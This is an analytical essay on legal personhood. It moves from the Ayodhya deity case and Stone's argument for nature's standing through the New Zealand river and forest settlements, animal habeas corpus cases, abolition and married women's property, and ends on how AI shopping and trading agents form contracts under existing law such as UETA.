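Nobody disputed that the deity was a legal person, and even the Waqf Board's lawyer accepted it. In November 2019 the Court awarded the deity the disputed land, 2.77 acres according to Outlook India's *Making Deity A Juridical Person Is Not New In Religio-legal Disputes*. The Court also ordered the government to create a trust to manage the site and to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque.

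The judges decided ownership on evidence about who had used and possessed the site, so legal personhood did not win the case by itself. Outlook India's *How 'Ram Lalla' Won Ayodhya Case* reports that Triloki Nath Pande, Ram's next friend by the time of the judgment, said making the deity a litigant had helped. The lawyer J Sai Deepak thought the religious order's case would have depended on the deity anyway. Pande seems closer to the truth, because the Court held that the order had sued too late and that the deity's suit was in time.

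The second plaintiff, the birthplace, lost its claim to be a legal person. Its lawyers said that Hindus worshipped the land itself as a deity, so nobody could possess or divide it. The judges replied that no founder had dedicated the land, so there was no gift without an owner, and that courts could already decide under ordinary property law who owned the site and who could pray there. They accepted that a natural object in which worshippers see a god, such as a rock or a tree, can be a legal person, but found no physical feature that distinguished this land from other land.

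They were also worried about people outside the faith. If belief alone could turn land into a person, Hindu worshippers could defeat every rival claim to it, and they might make the same argument about any place where a god had married or died. The Privy Council had raised a similar concern in 1940, in a case where a mosque in Lahore was itself a plaintiff. Other people can still claim land that belongs to a deity, but the birthplace's lawyers wanted a status that would have prevented anyone from claiming the land.

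## Rivers and land made legal persons

The judges in the Ayodhya case feared that making land a legal person would defeat everyone else's claims to it. Most supporters of rights for nature want something more modest, a way to take a polluter to court when nobody nearby can or will sue. Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed this for forests, rivers and oceans in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972). He suggested in a footnote that readers could apply the same analysis to animals and computers.

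### Stone's polluted stream

Stone set three tests for holding a legal right. The holder must be able to sue, the court must take account of harm to the holder itself, and the remedy must benefit the holder. A polluted stream failed all three under the common law.

Normally, only people who owned land downstream could sue over a polluted river. If a factory's waste cost a hundred landowners $100 a year each, each might decide a lawsuit wasn't worth the trouble, and some might depend on the factory for their living. If one did sue, the judge would weigh the factory's costs against the landowner's and ignore the harm to fish and turtles. In 1886 Pennsylvania's highest court let a coal company keep discharging mine water, reasoning that one person's inconvenience had to give way to a great public industry.

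Winning did not necessarily help the stream either. Suppose the pollution did $10,000 of damage a year to the stream but only $3,000 to the landowners, and that cleaning up would cost the factory $5,000. The factory would rather pay the landowners $3,000 and keep polluting. Even if the judge ordered it to stop, the landowners could accept a payment not to enforce the order.

Stone proposed giving a stream a guardian, like the one a court appoints for an adult who can no longer manage his affairs. An environmental group could apply for the position, inspect the stream, and sue in its name for the cost of dredging and restocking it. A court could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest.

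Stone answered the objection that nobody knows what a stream needs by saying that he could tell when his lawn needed water. He thought this was easier than telling whether "the United States" wanted to appeal against a judgment, which government lawyers decide all the time. His reply works less well for one of his own examples, a nuclear power station that saves a million homes $1 a year each but warms the sea enough to kill a rare kind of sea urchin. Preventing the harm would use up the whole saving. Stone suggested that the station's owner could start a colony of urchins somewhere else. A guardian would have to decide whether to accept that offer, and could not find the answer by studying the urchins.

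### Mineral King

Stone hurried his article into an issue of a law review for which Supreme Court Justice William Douglas was writing the preface. The Court was then considering a dispute over Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Forest Service had approved Disney's plan for a $35 million ski resort there, designed for 14,000 visitors a day. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued to stop it. The club chose not to rely on any harm to its own members because it wanted judges to accept it as a representative of the public.

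The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) by four votes to three. The majority accepted that spoiled scenery can count as an injury, but said that whoever sues must be among those injured.

In his dissent, Douglas cited Stone and proposed letting people sue in the valley's name. He pointed out that ships and corporations already went to court, and quoted Justice Brown's passage about the birth of a ship. He did not trust government agencies to protect the valley, because he thought the industries they regulated had too much influence over them. Douglas would have let anyone with a meaningful relation to a river speak for it, and his examples included a canoeist and a logger, who would probably ask a judge for different things. Stone's single guardian avoids this conflict, but it makes the choice of guardian very important.

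The majority had left the club free to amend its complaint, and it did so, saying that its members hiked in the valley. The case continued while support for the resort faded. In 1978 Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park, so the valley in the best-known judicial argument for nature's standing was preserved without being granted legal standing.

### Who owned the Whanganui River

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui, the country's third-longest river, a legal person in 2017, mainly to settle a dispute about ownership. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the British Crown promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, and the river's Māori tribes, or iwi, maintain that they never knowingly gave up possession of the river. Parliament set out the history in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. From the 1880s the Crown removed the weirs in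 which Māori caught eels and lampreys, so that steamboats could pass, and courts convicted people who tried to protect the weirs. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. In the twentieth century a hydroelectric scheme diverted water from the river's upper reaches.

The iwi went to court in 1938. *Whanganui tribes*, an entry in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, calls the case the longest-running in New Zealand's legal history. The iwi regarded the river as a single living whole, but English law divides a river into bed, banks and water, so they had to claim the bed. Several courts and tribunals found that they had held it in 1840, but the iwi lost the case in 1962.

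Later negotiations reached a deadlock. The iwi wanted authority over the river, but the Crown refused to return conservation land and the common law did not allow anyone to own flowing water (Reynecke, *The Braided River of Legal Personality*, 2022). In 2010 the legal scholar Jacinta Ruru and her student James Morris published an article comparing Stone's proposal with the Māori view of rivers as living beings. Janata Weekly's *Rights for Rivers* reports that officials and Māori leaders then took up the idea. Chris Finlayson, the minister in charge of the negotiations, summarised the result as "The river will own itself" in a statement published by the Māori development ministry, Te Puni Kōkiri (2016).

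The two sides described the arrangement differently. Gerrard Albert, the lead negotiator for the iwi, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why a New Zealand river now has legal personhood* that they had taken this approach because they considered the river an ancestor. Finlayson told the Whanganui Chronicle that the arrangement was no stranger than giving legal personality to a company or a family trust. Albert himself called the river's personhood a legal fiction in AP's *New Zealand river's personhood status offers hope to Māori*.

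### What the river received

The Act gives the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Two guardians act for it. The iwi and the government each nominate one and must appoint both jointly. Scoop's *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (2017) reports the appointment of the first two, Tariana Turia, a former cabinet minister, and Turama Hawira. The guardians must act in the river's interests, but they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. The state auditor checks their accounts. A separate group of up to 17 people writes a strategy for the river. Its members include representatives of the iwi, local councils, farmers and the power company Genesis Energy.

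The settlement included NZ$80 million in compensation, NZ$30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and NZ$1 million to set up the new arrangements, as the NZ Herald reported. The river holds the fund in its own name. The guardians take advice and then choose which applicants receive grants from the government's contribution.

Parliament limited both the river's property and its guardians' powers. The river owns only those parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, and the guardians cannot sell or mortgage them. Stretches that were in a national park or reserve remain in it, under the same managers. Private property, public access and existing permits, including the power companies' permits, continue. The Act creates no ownership of water or fish, and nobody needs the guardians' consent to take water, dam it or discharge waste into it. The guardians may have a say over the use of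 the riverbed, and a council can decide that an application to use the water affects them. The Crown also kept some of the liabilities of owning the riverbed.

Reynecke calls these arrangements "instrumentally hollow", because the guardians can decide little unless somebody delegates the power to them. This is broadly right about water, which matters most to a river, but less fair to the part of the Act that covers officials making decisions that affect the river under a long list of other statutes. Depending on the statute, these officials must either "recognise and provide for" the river's status or have particular regard to it. They may treat the status as decisive, and any written decision must explain how they took account of it. A council can still approve a harmful project, but people can challenge its reasons in court.

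Sanders argues in *Beyond Human Ownership* (2018) that a primary purpose of granting legal personality here was to regulate relationships between people, in this case the Crown and Māori. The Act's contents support this. More than half of the money listed in it went to the iwi as compensation, and the guardians' main power is to take part in decisions that others make.

### A forest and a mountain

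Parliament had first used the device three years earlier for Te Urewera, a forest that is the homeland of the Tūhoe people. The government made it a national park in 1954 without consulting them. In 2009 negotiators agreed that Tūhoe would own it, but the prime minister, John Key, withdrew the offer just before the signing. The two sides then settled on legal personality. The New Zealand Centre for Global Studies' *Legal Personhood of Natural Resources* (2022) explains that this let the government avoid the question of ownership and let Tūhoe avoid ownership as a Western concept, which did not fit their view of the forest as a living ancestor.

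Te Urewera received more than the river did. A 2014 Act ended its status as a national park and made it the owner of its own land. A board manages it, and after the first three years Tūhoe chose six of the nine members. Mongabay's *As Maori heal through nature, is legal personhood a tool* (2024) describes a management plan declaring that Western property rights no longer apply there. The board still can't sell the land and must keep it open to the public. Reynecke accepts that the Act moved control away from central government but thinks the Crown still constrains the board.

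In January 2025 Parliament unanimously made Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, and the peaks around it a legal person. The Crown had confiscated the mountain from local Māori in 1865. It remains a national park open to the public. The iwi choose four of the eight people who speak for the mountain, and the conservation minister appoints the other four. This arrangement is closer to the river's than to the forest's.

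### Constitutions, judges and voters

Elsewhere, campaigners and judges mostly used legal status to fight pollution or mining. That status was easier to challenge when it did not come from a national legislature or a constitution.

| Place | Source of the status | Who can act for it | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera, New Zealand | Act of Parliament, 2014 | A board with a Tūhoe majority | In force |
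| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Act of Parliament, 2017 | Two guardians | In force |
| Taranaki Maunga, New Zealand | Act of Parliament, 2025 | A body of eight | In force |
| All of nature, Ecuador | Constitution, 2008 | Anyone | In force |
| Atrato River, Colombia | Constitutional Court, 2016 | The government and local communities | In force |
| Ganges and Yamuna, India | Uttarakhand High Court, 2017 | Three officials | Suspended after four months |
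| Mar Menor lagoon, Spain | Act of parliament, 2022 | Official bodies, and anyone in court | Upheld in 2024 |
| Lake Erie, United States | Vote in the city of Toledo, 2019 | The city or any resident | Struck down in 2020 |

Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to exist and to maintain its cycles, and lets any person or community demand that the authorities respect that right. As Reynecke points out, this makes nature a holder of rights without calling it a legal person. Since anyone can sue, Ecuador doesn't need to appoint a permanent guardian for nature.

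In Colombia, Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities on the Atrato River complained that illegal gold miners were poisoning the river with mercury and that the state had done nothing about it. The Constitutional Court held that the river had rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. It ordered the government to clean up the river and share guardianship of it with the communities.

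The Indian case began as a dispute over encroachment on public land. In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, relying partly on earlier decisions about deities as property owners. It named three officials to represent the rivers. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers flow through several other states and asking whether flood victims could now sue the officials for damages. In July the Supreme Court of India stayed the ruling. A stay only suspends a decision while an appeal is pending, so Reynecke overstates its effect in writing that the Court removed the rivers' status. New Zealand's Parliament had dealt with liability for the riverbed in advance, which is easier to do in a long statute than in a judgment.

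The Mar Menor is a large saltwater lagoon in south-eastern Spain. Fertiliser from nearby farms feeds its algae, and in 2019 and 2021 thousands of dead fish washed ashore. Campaigners collected about 640,000 signatures for a law making the lagoon a legal person, and parliament passed it in September 2022. The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, but in November 2024 a majority of Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it and rejected the argument that giving rights to a lagoon offended human dignity.

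In 2014 toxic algae in Lake Erie, fed by fertiliser, made the tap water in Toledo, Ohio, unsafe for about half a million people. In February 2019 the city's voters approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which said that the lake had a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm sued the next day. A federal judge struck the measure down a year later because it was too vague and went beyond a city's powers. He asked how anyone could tell whether activities such as planting corn or catching fish violated it. In 2015 another federal judge had struck down a similar ordinance in Mora County, New Mexico, partly because it violated the constitutional rights of corporations. Some state legislatures have since passed laws against personhood for nature.

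### What changed on the ground

The clearest practical effect was in Los Cedros, a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador with endangered monkeys and frogs. The government had given a state mining company and its Canadian partner permission to explore about two-thirds of the forest. In November 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court cancelled the permits and banned mining there, and exploration stopped. The judges relied on the rights of nature and held that the state must act cautiously when a project might drive a species to extinction. They also relied on local people's rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation, so it is hard to say whether the companies would have won without the rights of nature.

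An earlier Ecuadorian case had a weaker result. Two landowners sued in the name of the Vilcabamba River after builders widening a road dumped rock and soil into it. In 2011 a provincial court ordered the provincial government to stop and to repair the damage. The landowners later went back to court, complaining that the government had not fully complied.

The 2016 judgment on the Atrato produced plans, committees and a recognised role for community guardians, but illegal mining and mercury pollution continued. The main obstacle was the armed groups that controlled much of the region, and the river's new legal status did nothing to remove them.

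It is hard to credit the law for the Mar Menor's restoration programme. Spain's government announced the programme, worth about €480 million, in late 2021, almost a year before the lagoon became a legal person. Public anger about the dead fish probably explains both the programme and the law. The Ganges and Yamuna provide no evidence either way, because their legal personhood lasted less than four months.

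The Whanganui has had its status for longer, and people who work on the river seem to behave differently. A project to rebuild the port at its mouth, for example, adopted the Act's values as its guiding principles. But the power scheme still diverts water from the upper river, under permits that run until 2039, and there is no good evidence that the water is cleaner because the river is a legal person. The fund is the most definite gain, although the government could have given the same money to an ordinary trust.

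No study seems to have compared similar rivers with and without legal status for long enough to isolate its effect. Such a comparison would be difficult because campaigners tend to seek the status for rivers that are already in serious trouble.

### Would ordinary environmental law do as well?

Many lawyers think legislatures could get the same protection by letting more people sue under ordinary environmental statutes. Stone anticipated this argument. He noted that the American cases widening standing depended on the wording of particular federal statutes and mostly concerned federal agencies, so they did not help a stream polluted by a private company. He also thought a permanent guardian would come to know the river better than a group formed for one lawsuit. If the guardian lost, the judgment would bind the river, so opponents of a project could not sue again under another name.

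Later American statutes let citizens sue private polluters directly, but citizens still have to show an injury of their own, and judges can make that harder. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that conservationists who had visited the habitats of endangered animals abroad could not sue, because they hoped to return but had no definite plans to do so. A guardian suing on the animals' behalf would not have had to show any travel plans.

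Legislatures can remove that requirement without creating a legal person, where their constitutions allow it. Portugal, for instance, lets any citizen sue to protect the environment. Much of the Spanish law's effect in court comes from a similar rule, which lets anyone bring a case on behalf of the Mar Menor.

Stone's other two tests concerned harm to nature itself and who gets the money. American statutes now cover much of this too. After an oil spill, government trustees can claim the cost of restoring the damaged coast and wildlife, and must spend the money on that work. In 2016 BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for such restoration after the Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico. This did not require making the Gulf a legal person, and the sum is several hundred times larger than the Whanganui's fund. However, the trustees are public agencies, and Stone wanted a guardian independent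 of them.

Lake Erie offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. The Lake Erie Bill of Rights never protected the lake. An environmental group and the county around Toledo also sued under the federal Clean Water Act, and as a result Ohio adopted a limit in 2023 on phosphorus entering the lake from the Maumee River, the largest source. The group considers the limit too weak and has gone back to court to challenge it.

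Ordinary law can also fail. In 2019 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty, found that New Zealand's Resource Management Act had allowed a serious decline in the quality of many ancestral waters (RNZ, *Waitangi Tribunal slams Crown over freshwater failures*, 2019). This finding is a weaker argument for legal personhood than it seems, because the Whanganui's guardians depend on the same Act. Councils still use the Act to decide who may take water from the river or discharge waste into it.

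The reply seems mostly right about pollution. Strict limits, money for restoration and an independent person who can sue appear to matter more than whether the river is the plaintiff. The reply fits the New Zealand settlements much less well. Wider standing would have let the iwi object to more projects, but the Crown would still have owned the riverbed. The iwi could have accepted a trust or a company as owner, which might have worked just as well for most practical purposes, but neither arrangement would have treated the river as an ancestor.

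## Animals, and whether convenience or moral argument decided the cases

The Whanganui tribes wanted the law to treat their river as the ancestor they believe it to be. Campaigners for chimpanzees and elephants also want recognition for its own sake, and in one way their moral claim is stronger, because elephants, unlike rivers, can suffer. But they have had much less success, and no American court has ever held that an animal is a legal person.

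The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, brought most of the American cases. It asks judges for habeas corpus, an order that makes whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention. Anyone can apply on a prisoner's behalf, and in many states judges developed the remedy themselves, so they could extend it without a new statute. The group asks for only one of the rights that come with legal personhood, freedom from unjustified confinement.

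### Tommy and the argument from duties

In December 2013 the group applied to court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him in upstate New York. The group said he was held in a small cage in a warehouse, but it did not claim that his owners had broken any law. It submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are self-aware and make their own choices, and asked the judges to count Tommy as a person for the purpose of the application.

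In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, five appeal judges refused to grant a chimpanzee the right to liberty. Presiding Justice Peters (2014) reasoned that society grants rights in exchange for its members' acceptance of duties, and that a chimpanzee should not have this right because it cannot have duties or answer for breaking them. On this reasoning, a corporation can be a person because it has duties. Babies have no duties either, but Peters wrote in a footnote that human beings collectively can bear responsibility even if some individuals cannot.

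In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise called this reasoning unprecedented. Peters had relied on a law dictionary that misquoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person by "rights and duties". Salmond had written "rights or duties", and the dictionary's editor later agreed to correct the entry. Kurki points out that requiring both would exclude infants and young children from legal personhood.

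New York's highest court declined to hear a second round of appeals for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with that outcome because the Nonhuman Rights Project had brought such petitions before. But he pointed out that people can seek habeas corpus for an infant or for a parent with dementia, so eligibility can't depend on the ability to bear duties. He thought the lower courts' only remaining reason was that a chimpanzee is not human.

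Fahey seems right. The footnote replaces a test about the individual with a test about its species, and Peters gave no reason for the change. Elsewhere, the law does not require a holder of rights to have duties, or the reverse. An infant can own a house without being liable for anyone's injuries, and a ship that has no rights can still owe damages.

### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years when her case reached the same court. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because they were hostile to each other. The group wanted to move her from an enclosure of about one acre to a sanctuary, and a 2,300-acre sanctuary in California had offered to take her.

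In June 2022 the judges ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, repeated the argument from duties but relied more heavily on two others. She wrote that habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, however intelligent an elephant may be. She also thought a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, because judges had no clear way to decide which species qualified.

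In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson cited the history of habeas corpus. In 1772 an English court used it to free James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner was holding him on a ship bound for Jamaica. In the 1850s a New York judge freed eight people whose owner was taking them from Virginia to Texas. Neither ruling abolished slavery. Judges also used habeas corpus to remove wives and children from abusive husbands and fathers who had legal authority over them. Wilson concluded that a court could examine one elephant's confinement without deciding the fate of every other animal. DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people "odious".

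The majority had the better argument about consequences. Wilson would have weighed the value of freedom to the animal against the value of its confinement to the owner and society, and that test could easily apply to a pig in a farm crate. He and the other dissenter, Judge Jenny Rivera, tried to exclude domestic animals because people had bred them to live with humans, but that does little to show that a pig minds a crate less than an elephant minds a zoo. The majority, however, never really explained why a claimant should have to be human, beyond saying that the law had always required it.

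### Later American cases

Judges in other states have also left the question to legislators. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elderly African elephants. Colorado lets "any person" apply for habeas corpus, and the state's general definition of "person" includes companies and trusts. The justices nevertheless read the word in the habeas statute to mean human beings, and said legislators would have mentioned animals if they had wanted to include them. The trial judge had also said that the group had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants, a problem that also troubled Indian judges in the temple cases.

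Pluta (2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*) reported in July that Michigan's highest court had refused to hear an appeal on behalf of chimpanzees in a local zoo. One justice would have taken the case, according to Coleman (2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). In October, a Pennsylvania appeal court took only a few pages to decide a case about five elephants. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Judge Kunselman (2026) called the elephants "chattels", meaning movable property, and wrote that chattels have no right to habeas corpus.

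The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court heard the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo, on 9 November and has yet to rule. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that the group that brought the case is asking for a hearing on whether the elephants can go free. Eugene M. Fahey, a retired judge, supports the group in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026).

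A claim to property failed, as the claims to liberty did. In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia took a grinning self-portrait with a camera belonging to the photographer David Slater. The campaign group PETA sued Slater on behalf of the monkey, which it called Naruto, for infringing the monkey's copyright. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) a federal appeal court followed an earlier decision about whales and dolphins. It held that the Constitution did not prevent an animal from suing, but that Congress had to authorise such lawsuits plainly, and the Copyright Act did not do so. PETA had already settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. The judges suspected PETA of using the monkey to pursue its own interests.

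### Sandra, Cecilia and Estrellita

Some judges in Latin America have been more willing to give animals rights. In 2014 a senior Argentine criminal court remarked that Sandra, an orangutan in the Buenos Aires zoo, should count as a holder of rights. In 2015 a city judge, Elena Liberatori, called her a "non-human person" and ordered the city to provide better conditions. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

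The first clear success with habeas corpus came in 2016, also in Argentina. Cecilia, a chimpanzee in the Mendoza zoo, had lived alone since her companions died, and Judge María Alejandra Mauricio ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Mauricio relied partly on the public's right to a healthy environment, and insisted that she was not giving animals human rights. Both zoos closed to visitors in 2016, so by the time the two apes left, no one had much to gain from keeping them.

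Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived in a librarian's home in Ecuador for 18 years when officials seized her in 2019, because keeping a wild animal was illegal. They took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian applied for habeas corpus to get the monkey back, not knowing that Estrellita had died. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that individual wild animals have rights under the part of the constitution that protects nature. It held that both the officials and the librarian had violated Estrellita's rights, but accepted that people may still raise and eat animals. Judges in most other countries could not easily copy this ruling, because their constitutions give nature no rights.

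### What cruelty laws do

Peters and DiFiore pointed out that other laws protect animals. New York makes it a crime to torture, starve or abandon an animal, and its judges may consider a pet's best interests in a divorce. Laws like these impose duties on people, and Wilson argued that they give animals matching rights. But an animal cannot go to court to enforce such a right, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

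An Oregon horse called Justice also could not claim compensation. His former owner pleaded guilty to neglecting him and agreed to pay for his care up to July 2017. In 2018 the Animal Legal Defense Fund sued her in the horse's name for the cost of treating his lasting injuries. The courts dismissed the claim because a horse cannot sue. Legislators could provide for such costs without making horses legal persons, for instance by requiring offenders to pay for future care.

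Cruelty laws did not help Happy, because the group accepted that the zoo complied with them. The group objected to the confinement itself, which New York law allowed.

### Who asked, and who paid

The animal cases differ from the earlier ones in almost every respect that might explain a grant of legal status.

| | Who asked | Incidents granted | Main ground | Who represents it | Who bore the cost |
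|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business company | Merchants, directors and governments | Most of those in private law, and some constitutional rights | Convenience | Directors | Owners' private creditors, and accident victims |
| Ship | Creditors and accident victims | Liability up to its own value | Convenience | Nobody for its own sake | Shipowners and later buyers |
| Trust | Landowners and families, later investors | None for a traditional trust; ownership, suing and liability for a statutory one | Protecting family property, later business convenience | Trustees | Feudal lords and the Crown |
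| Hindu deity | Worshippers and managers | Ownership, suing, being sued and paying tax | Religious custom and the need for an owner | The shebait or a next friend | Managers who wanted the property for themselves |
| Whanganui River | Māori tribes and the government | Full status on paper, part of the riverbed and a fund | Settling a dispute, and respect for a belief | Two guardians | Mostly the government |
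| Apes and elephants in the United States | Campaigners | None | Moral argument | A campaign group, if judges allow it | Zoos, and judges feared farmers and researchers too |

Commercial convenience explains the cases of companies and ships well, because the Dutch East India Company's directors and French creditors were willing to use substitutes for legal personhood. It only partly explains the case of the Hindu deity, because the judges followed religious custom in choosing the owner. It explains the case of the Whanganui River poorly, because a trust could have held the riverbed.

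The best explanation for the New Zealand acts is that they settled a political dispute, but this explains few of the other cases. At Ayodhya, for example, judges had accepted deities as owners long before the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

### Abolition

The abolition of slavery differs from the other cases because enslaved people were human beings whom the law treated as property, but it tests whether moral argument can defeat commercial interest. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery after its Caribbean colonies had lost much of their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it in 1807, and most later historians have agreed with him on that point.

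The American case is even harder to explain by convenience. In 1860 enslaved people in the United States had a market value of roughly $3 billion, more than the country's railways and factories combined, and their owners fought a war to keep them enslaved.

Britain abolished slavery partly for moral reasons, but a revolt and payments to slave owners also helped. A large uprising in Jamaica at the end of 1831 persuaded many British politicians that slavery could not last. Parliament's 1833 abolition act then set aside £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, to compensate slave owners. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several more years.

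### Married women's property

Under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife's legal identity merged with her husband's. He owned her wages and movable property and controlled her land. Rich families avoided much of this by giving a daughter's property to trustees, who kept it away from her husband and his creditors.

In 1839, after a financial crash in which many families had lost property to a husband's creditors, Mississippi passed one of the first American acts to change the rule. Most of the act concerned slaves, people who had almost no rights of their own. It let a wife own them, but her husband still managed them and took the profit from their work. This was asset partitioning within a family, and it gave the wife little power.

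New York's act of April 1848 went further and let a wife hold property as if she were single. Wealthy landowners supported it because they worried what sons-in-law might do with their daughters' inheritances. Campaigners such as Ernestine Rose, who had collected signatures for reform since 1836, supported it because they thought the old law unjust. It is hard to say which group mattered more, since both wanted the same clause.

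Moral argument seems to have mattered more in the later acts on married women's property. In 1860 New York gave wives their own wages and the right to sue. English wives gained control of their earnings in 1870 and of nearly all their property in 1882, after long campaigns by women. If Parliament had wanted only to protect family wealth, it could have made trusts cheaper instead. Chesterman describes full legal personhood for women as a political achievement, a description that fits the later acts better than Mississippi's.

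Creditors influenced the details throughout. The 1870 act freed husbands from debts their wives had incurred before marriage, but gave creditors no reliable way to collect from the wives. Traders complained, and in 1874 Parliament made husbands liable again, up to the value of the property they had received through the marriage. Like companies, married women gained their rights in stages, and they could own property decades before they could vote.

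### Organised groups and their opponents

Almost every successful grant had the backing of an organised group that expected to gain from it, such as a company's directors, a repair yard or a Māori tribe. Elephants also have organised campaigners, but the campaigners gain nothing for themselves when an elephant moves to a sanctuary. This may be the most important difference between the animal cases and the others.

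However, many organised groups with a lot to gain have failed, such as the Toledo voters who wanted clean drinking water. The explanation works better if it also considers who would lose. In 1855 nobody knew which pedestrians a limited company would one day injure, so those pedestrians could not organise against limited liability. New Zealand's Parliament protected the power companies' existing permits, and Britain's compensated the slave owners. Toledo's measure, by contrast, threatened identifiable farmers, who could go to court at once. DiFiore listed farmers, researchers, pet owners and the police among those who might have to defend their animals in court.

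American slave owners do not fit, because they were powerful and nobody paid them off. It took a war to defeat them.

The common claim that convenience mattered more than moral argument is therefore about right for companies and ships, but wrong as a general rule. Moral argument alone has won very little for nonhumans. When it succeeded for humans, it was usually backed by people with practical reasons to support the change, or by force.

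### What the list leaves out

This evidence suffers from selection bias because it comes from a handful of cases, most of them well known because something did become a legal person. Testing whether convenience produces legal persons also requires looking for things that would have been convenient to make legal persons but never became one. Cars resemble ships in that they travel far, injure strangers and often belong to people who can't pay, but legislators made drivers buy insurance instead of letting victims sue the car. People also do business through both Scottish partnerships, which are legal persons separate from their partners, and English ones, which are not.

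The American animal cases have a different bias, because the Nonhuman Rights Project chose unusually intelligent animals and could choose where to sue. A case for a pig would probably be even harder to win than the project's defeats suggest.

The economist Timur Kuran studied a much larger case of a missing legal person, the business corporation, in *The Long Divergence* (2011). Islamic law had long recognized the waqf, an endowment in which a founder permanently dedicated property, usually land or buildings, to a purpose such as a school or a fountain. A manager ran it under a judge's supervision. Some scholars think the waqf had a limited legal personality. But the founder's instructions bound every later manager, so a waqf could not easily change its purpose or move its money into a new venture. Merchants used partnerships, which ended when a partner died. The business corporation arrived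 only in the nineteenth century, when the Ottoman Empire borrowed from European law.

Kuran argues that few merchants felt the need for anything else. Inheritance rules divided most of a dead partner's estate among many relatives, who could demand their shares at once. Merchants reduced this risk by keeping their partnerships small and short, and a partnership of three people for one voyage had no use for permanent capital or tradable shares. Wealthy people who feared that a ruler would seize their property could already protect it in a waqf.

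If Kuran is right, a legal form can be useful to a whole economy for centuries without anyone asking for it. Convenience would then lead to legal personhood only when particular people feel the need and can press for a change, as the Dutch directors did when they had forts to pay for. Some historians doubt that the lack of corporations did much harm before railways and factories required large amounts of permanent capital. If they are right, the Middle East is weaker evidence against the convenience theory, because corporations would have been less useful there for most of the period.

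## How AI can already act through existing legal forms

If Kuran is right that people press for a new kind of legal person only when they feel the lack of one, demand for AI personhood should depend partly on what businesses can do without it. Businesses can already use AI systems to buy goods, trade securities and run small shops. In each case, a person or company owns what the systems acquire and is responsible for meeting the obligations they take on.

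### Contracts nobody has read

Suppose Nadia tells an AI shopping agent to keep her office supplied with printer ink. It orders forty cartridges from a retailer, whose own software accepts the order, and no human sees any of this. In most of the United States, Nadia has probably bought forty cartridges. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer, and a federal statute has many similar provisions.

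UETA does not make the software a party to the contract. Its definition of a person includes companies and trusts but not computer programs, and the official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. A contract normally requires both sides to intend to make one, and under the comments, that intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left judges to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

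Singapore's highest court reasoned in a similar way in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led one trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake. The judges asked what the seller's programmer had known and intended, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it works less well for a language model, because its developers did not decide how it would respond to a particular price.

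An electronic agent is not an agent in the ordinary legal sense. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that an agent must agree to act for someone else, which software does not do. The difference affects who bears the loss when something goes wrong. If an employee orders forty cartridges without authority, the employer may be able to refuse them, and the shop can then claim from the employee. An AI system has no money of its own, so the loss falls on Nadia, the shop or the company that supplied the software.

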